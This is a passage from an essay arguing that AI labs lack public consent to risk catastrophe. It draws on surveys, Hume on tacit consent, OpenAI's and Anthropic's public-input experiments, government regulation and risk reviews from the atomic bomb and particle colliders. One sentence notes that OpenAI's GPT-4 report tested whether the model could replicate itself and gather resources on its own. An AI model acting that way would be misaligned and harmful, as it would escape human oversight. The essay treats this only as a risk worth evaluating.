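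How much people say they know about AI doesn't settle the question either. In a June 2026 survey of 3,152 US adults, Gallup (2026) found that 68% described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year before. Attitudes toward AI worsened as that share rose, but people often overrate what they know.

A better test would give people the arguments and then ask them again. Few researchers have tried this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes one attempt, a survey of the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard in March. People who attend a talk about AI don't represent the public as a whole, so researchers would have to repeat the survey with a random sample and with speakers on both sides.

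Because the lab needs the public's consent, its critics don't have to prove that the public has refused. This makes the complaint about the public's ignorance less important. If a patient refuses an operation because she has confused it with a different one, her surgeon should explain the mistake, but he can't treat her confusion as permission.

A lab also can't rely on presumed consent while discounting the polls, since nobody may presume that a person would agree when she is known to object. The lab might correctly reply that the objections of a few thousand strangers don't show what any particular person thinks, but then it can't claim to know that any particular person would agree.

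### Have people agreed already?

Amodei admitted on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that nobody had elected him or Altman. Most people who run companies are also unelected, and usually nobody minds, because their customers choose to deal with them. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users. A defender could argue that these people have consented to the risk by using it, since they have heard that AI might be dangerous and their subscriptions pay for the next model.

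David Hume answered a similar argument in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Locke had held that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. Hume thought it absurd to say this of a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages. He compared it to saying that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on the ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave.

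AI users are freer than Hume's passenger in one way, since they can delete the app and will probably be fine. But if superintelligence killed everyone, people who had closed their accounts in protest would die too, as would the nearly seven billion people who never had one. A choice that doesn't affect whether someone faces a danger can't show that they accept the danger.

People's use of AI is also a poor guide to whether they approve of it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, while trust in AI remained low and more people were concerned than excited about it. These findings are compatible, just as someone can drive to work every day and vote for cleaner air. Heavy use is good evidence that people value today's chatbots, and it supports the companies' claim that AI brings benefits, but it is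 very weak evidence of what users would risk for a superintelligence.

In 2016, according to Truthdig, Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board. Truthdig's writer calls the statement a lie, but the plan may have been sincere and later fallen through.

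In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each, through a program called Democratic Inputs to AI, to try out ways of asking the public for rules that AI systems should follow. Its sample questions, such as how an assistant should discuss public figures and when it should give medical or legal advice, required the teams to assume that there would be an assistant.

Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on the public's answers. For Collective Constitutional AI, also in 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, and asked about a thousand Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles a chatbot is trained to follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on each other's. Roughly half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people,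 and Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to Claude's constitution.

These were serious experiments, and they undermine the excuse that ordinary people can't handle questions about AI. But helping to decide how a chatbot behaves isn't consent to the risk of developing AI. Neither company asked whether it should build much more powerful systems, what chance of disaster would be too high, or what should make it stop. A thousand people who can vote on whether a chatbot should be impartial can also vote on whether a 5% risk of extinction is acceptable, so the same methods could have handled those questions.

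### Permission from governments

The most promising argument that the public has consented relies on elected governments. People in democracies choose representatives to decide about dangers that nobody can handle alone. Those representatives have heard the warnings and could stop the labs, but have let them continue. Noetel mentions that the European Union regulated AI in 2024 and that California now regulates the most advanced models. Voters who think this is too little can elect someone else.

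This argument works well for ordinary risks such as traffic. It is weaker for AI, partly because nobody has yet offered voters a clear choice about the risk, so they haven't knowingly handed the decision to the labs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania finds that concern about AI crosses party lines in the United States, and its researcher Matt Levendusky says the public is still "waiting to see what politicians will do". In the Australian survey, 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology.

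Existing rules require companies to test their models, report incidents and publish safety plans. They don't approve a specific level of catastrophic risk, so they don't amount to public consent either.

Even an explicit licence from Congress couldn't supply the consent of people outside the United States, who make up about 96% of the world's population and can't vote in its elections. A similar problem arose on a smaller scale in the 1930s, when fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The smelter was legal in Canada, but an international tribunal held that no state may let its territory be the source of serious injury by fumes to another, and Canada had to pay for the damage. Canada's authority to speak for the Canadians who lived near the smelter did not extend to accepting the damage on behalf of American farmers.

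Agreement between many governments would come closer to public consent. If the United States, China, India, Nigeria and most other countries ratified a treaty that allowed a launch under agreed conditions, a Nigerian could at least say her own government had taken part. But many governments don't represent their people, and a dictator's signature is poor evidence of what his subjects would accept.

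### The trouble with vetoes

All this can make the standard look impossible to meet. As section 1 explained, it is misleading to speak of each person's consent unless each person has a veto, but such a veto would stop almost any large project. If only one person in a billion objected to superintelligence, that would be about eight people, and any one of them could block it.

In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Sven Ove Hansson argues that informed consent works in medicine because a doctor deals with one patient at a time. An engineering project affects many people, it is often unclear exactly who they are, and they can't each have a veto. His most useful point here is that asking for consent brings people in only at the last stage, after someone else has worked out the options. If a town council spends ten years planning a motorway and then asks residents to approve it, those who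 might have preferred a railway aren't offered one.

The same could happen with AI. If the labs asked people to choose between launching superintelligence next year and leaving it to a careless rival, most might choose the launch, but they would have had no say in how those became the only two options. On Hansson's view, the public should have been involved much earlier, when the companies were deciding what to build and how fast.

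Häggström thinks geoengineering may be the closest comparison to advanced AI. One proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which would change the weather for everyone, including people who objected. *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, examines whether explicit, implied or hypothetical consent could apply to such a project. People who demand consent often mean only explicit consent, which is impossible to get from eight billion people. But the other two kinds don't serve a lab any better. Implied consent faces Hume's objection that staying on a ship isn't consent if the only way to leave is to drown, and hypothetical consent can't give anyone the final say. Geoengineers could also stop spraying if the monsoon failed. Stopping suddenly would be dangerous, but people would still be alive to decide what to do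 next, which might not be true after an AI disaster.

### A solid majority

Häggström would replace the individual veto with a collective decision, which he has described both as informed elections about AI risk and as consent from a "solid majority" of the world's population. These are different tests because no election covers the whole world. Voters could approve a launch in every country that builds AI and reject it everywhere else.

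He doesn't say how large a solid majority is, but he is right to ask for more than 51%. Suppose a hundred people live in a valley, and an engineer offers to build a dam that would make them all rich but has a 5% chance of bursting and drowning everyone. If 51 vote for it, the other 49 have a strong complaint. People who lose a vote on taxes can usually campaign to reverse it, but these 49 couldn't do that after the dam burst. A milder version of this concern is why many countries require at least a two-thirds vote to change their constitutions.

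Even a very large majority vote wouldn't mean that the people who were outvoted had consented. It would give the decision a kind of authority that they have reason to respect, provided that they had a fair hearing and an equal vote, and that people didn't split along lines that put all the danger on one side. Age could be one such line, as the example of the twins and their grandmother suggests. A large majority would be less reassuring if the old could outvote the young on an early launch, or if citizens of rich countries could outvote those of poor ones.

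The demand for an informed electorate is harder to meet. Voters already decide about central banks and nuclear weapons without understanding either very well, and if they had to understand AI first, no vote on it would ever count. A more practical method is to choose a small group by lottery and give it time to learn. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, 99 citizens chosen this way heard from experts and campaigners over several weekends and recommended changing the law. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change brought together a hundred people from around the world, also chosen by lottery. Although such a group can't consent for the rest of humanity, it can show voters and governments what people like them think after hearing both sides.

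### Against "democratizing AI"

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is the right goal. His *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) criticizes the popular idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that many of these decisions don't need special democratic approval, and that legislatures, courts and regulators already handle much of this work. Participation also takes time that a nurse with two jobs doesn't have, so the people who turn up tend to be those with free evenings and strong opinions. And a public meeting can overlook the people whom a decision harms most.

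The empty meetings about PolyHeme are good evidence for his view. Anyone who wants every neighbourhood to discuss every new model should explain who would attend. A bank also doesn't need the public's approval to sort its mail with AI.

His objections are weaker against asking the public about superintelligence. A company that puts everyone's life at risk is using a kind of power that private businesses don't normally have, so the need for public approval is much greater. One decision about a catastrophic risk would also take far less of the nurse's time than a thousand decisions about chatbots. And no existing institution has answered the question, so they don't make asking the public redundant.

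Himmelreich wants to make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic, rather than have everyone take part directly. On this view, a parliament might set the highest acceptable risk, and a regulator would then decide whether a particular system stayed within that limit. Many people seem to like this division of labour. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents chose international scientific organizations and national regulators first, and put the companies fourth. Altman's pledge that the key decisions should be made through democratic processes would also fit this arrangement, as long as the lab waited for those decisions before going ahead.

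### The bomb and the colliders

Scientists have faced a risk to everyone on Earth before. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them looked into it and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report, as Häggström quotes it, by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The army carried out the first test, Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945.

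Häggström sees the same attitude in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI thought the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, noted that more research was needed, and released it. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists. Their written report dates from 1946, a year after the test, and Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, had long been confident that ignition was impossible. Still, only a small circle knew that anyone had considered the question.

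According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed the story. If Compton did set that limit, he set it for more than two billion people without asking them. A risk of that size amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Three in a million is more than 30,000 times lower than the bottom of the range Amodei gave in 2023.

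The organizers of the Trinity test had an excuse that AI labs lack, because they were at war and a public debate would have told the enemy about the bomb. But secrecy also hid the more ordinary danger of radioactive dust, which fell on ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning. Those residents would have been the obvious people to ask first if the army had been required to ask anyone. Congress didn't extend compensation to people in New Mexico until 2025.

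Particle physicists handled a similar worry more openly. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory switched on a new collider in 2000, some people feared that it might create a tiny black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory asked four physicists to review the danger and published their report. CERN, the European laboratory, later did the same for its Large Hadron Collider. Much of the physicists' case rested on the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and other bodies at enormous energies for billions of years without destroying them.

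No public vote followed, and few people now think there should have been one. The reviews tried to show, with an argument any physicist could check, that there was practically no risk to accept. They didn't claim that everyone would accept the risk for the sake of physics. A lab that could show the same for superintelligence would hardly need to appeal to its mission. But the labs have no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays, because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, and their own leaders think the danger is real.

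The collider reviews had weaknesses as well. Adrian Kent's *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) argued that some of the reassuring risk bounds were too weak. One team had used astronomical evidence to put the chance of disaster below one in 50 million, which, with six billion people alive, still allowed for 120 expected deaths. Kent, a physicist, calculated that consistency with the rules that protect the public from radiation would require a limit of about one in a thousand trillion a year. He objected that scientists had decided what counted as safe only after building the machine. He wasn't claiming that the colliders were dangerous, since the Brookhaven team's main argument was theoretical and didn't depend on such bounds.

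In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg also warned that when experts calculate a risk of one in a billion, the larger danger is often that the calculation contains a mistake. If one such argument in a thousand is flawed, the estimate can't be taken at face value. This warning applies more strongly to AI, where researchers disagree about the basic theory as well as the calculations.

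Kent proposed that societies agree in advance on an acceptable limit to the risk, and that people with no stake in the experiment then investigate whether it meets that limit. Neither step would require every person's consent. For AI, legislatures could debate the limit, and evaluators who hold no shares in the labs could investigate whether the labs meet it. The labs would have to accept in advance that the evaluators might find the risk too high.
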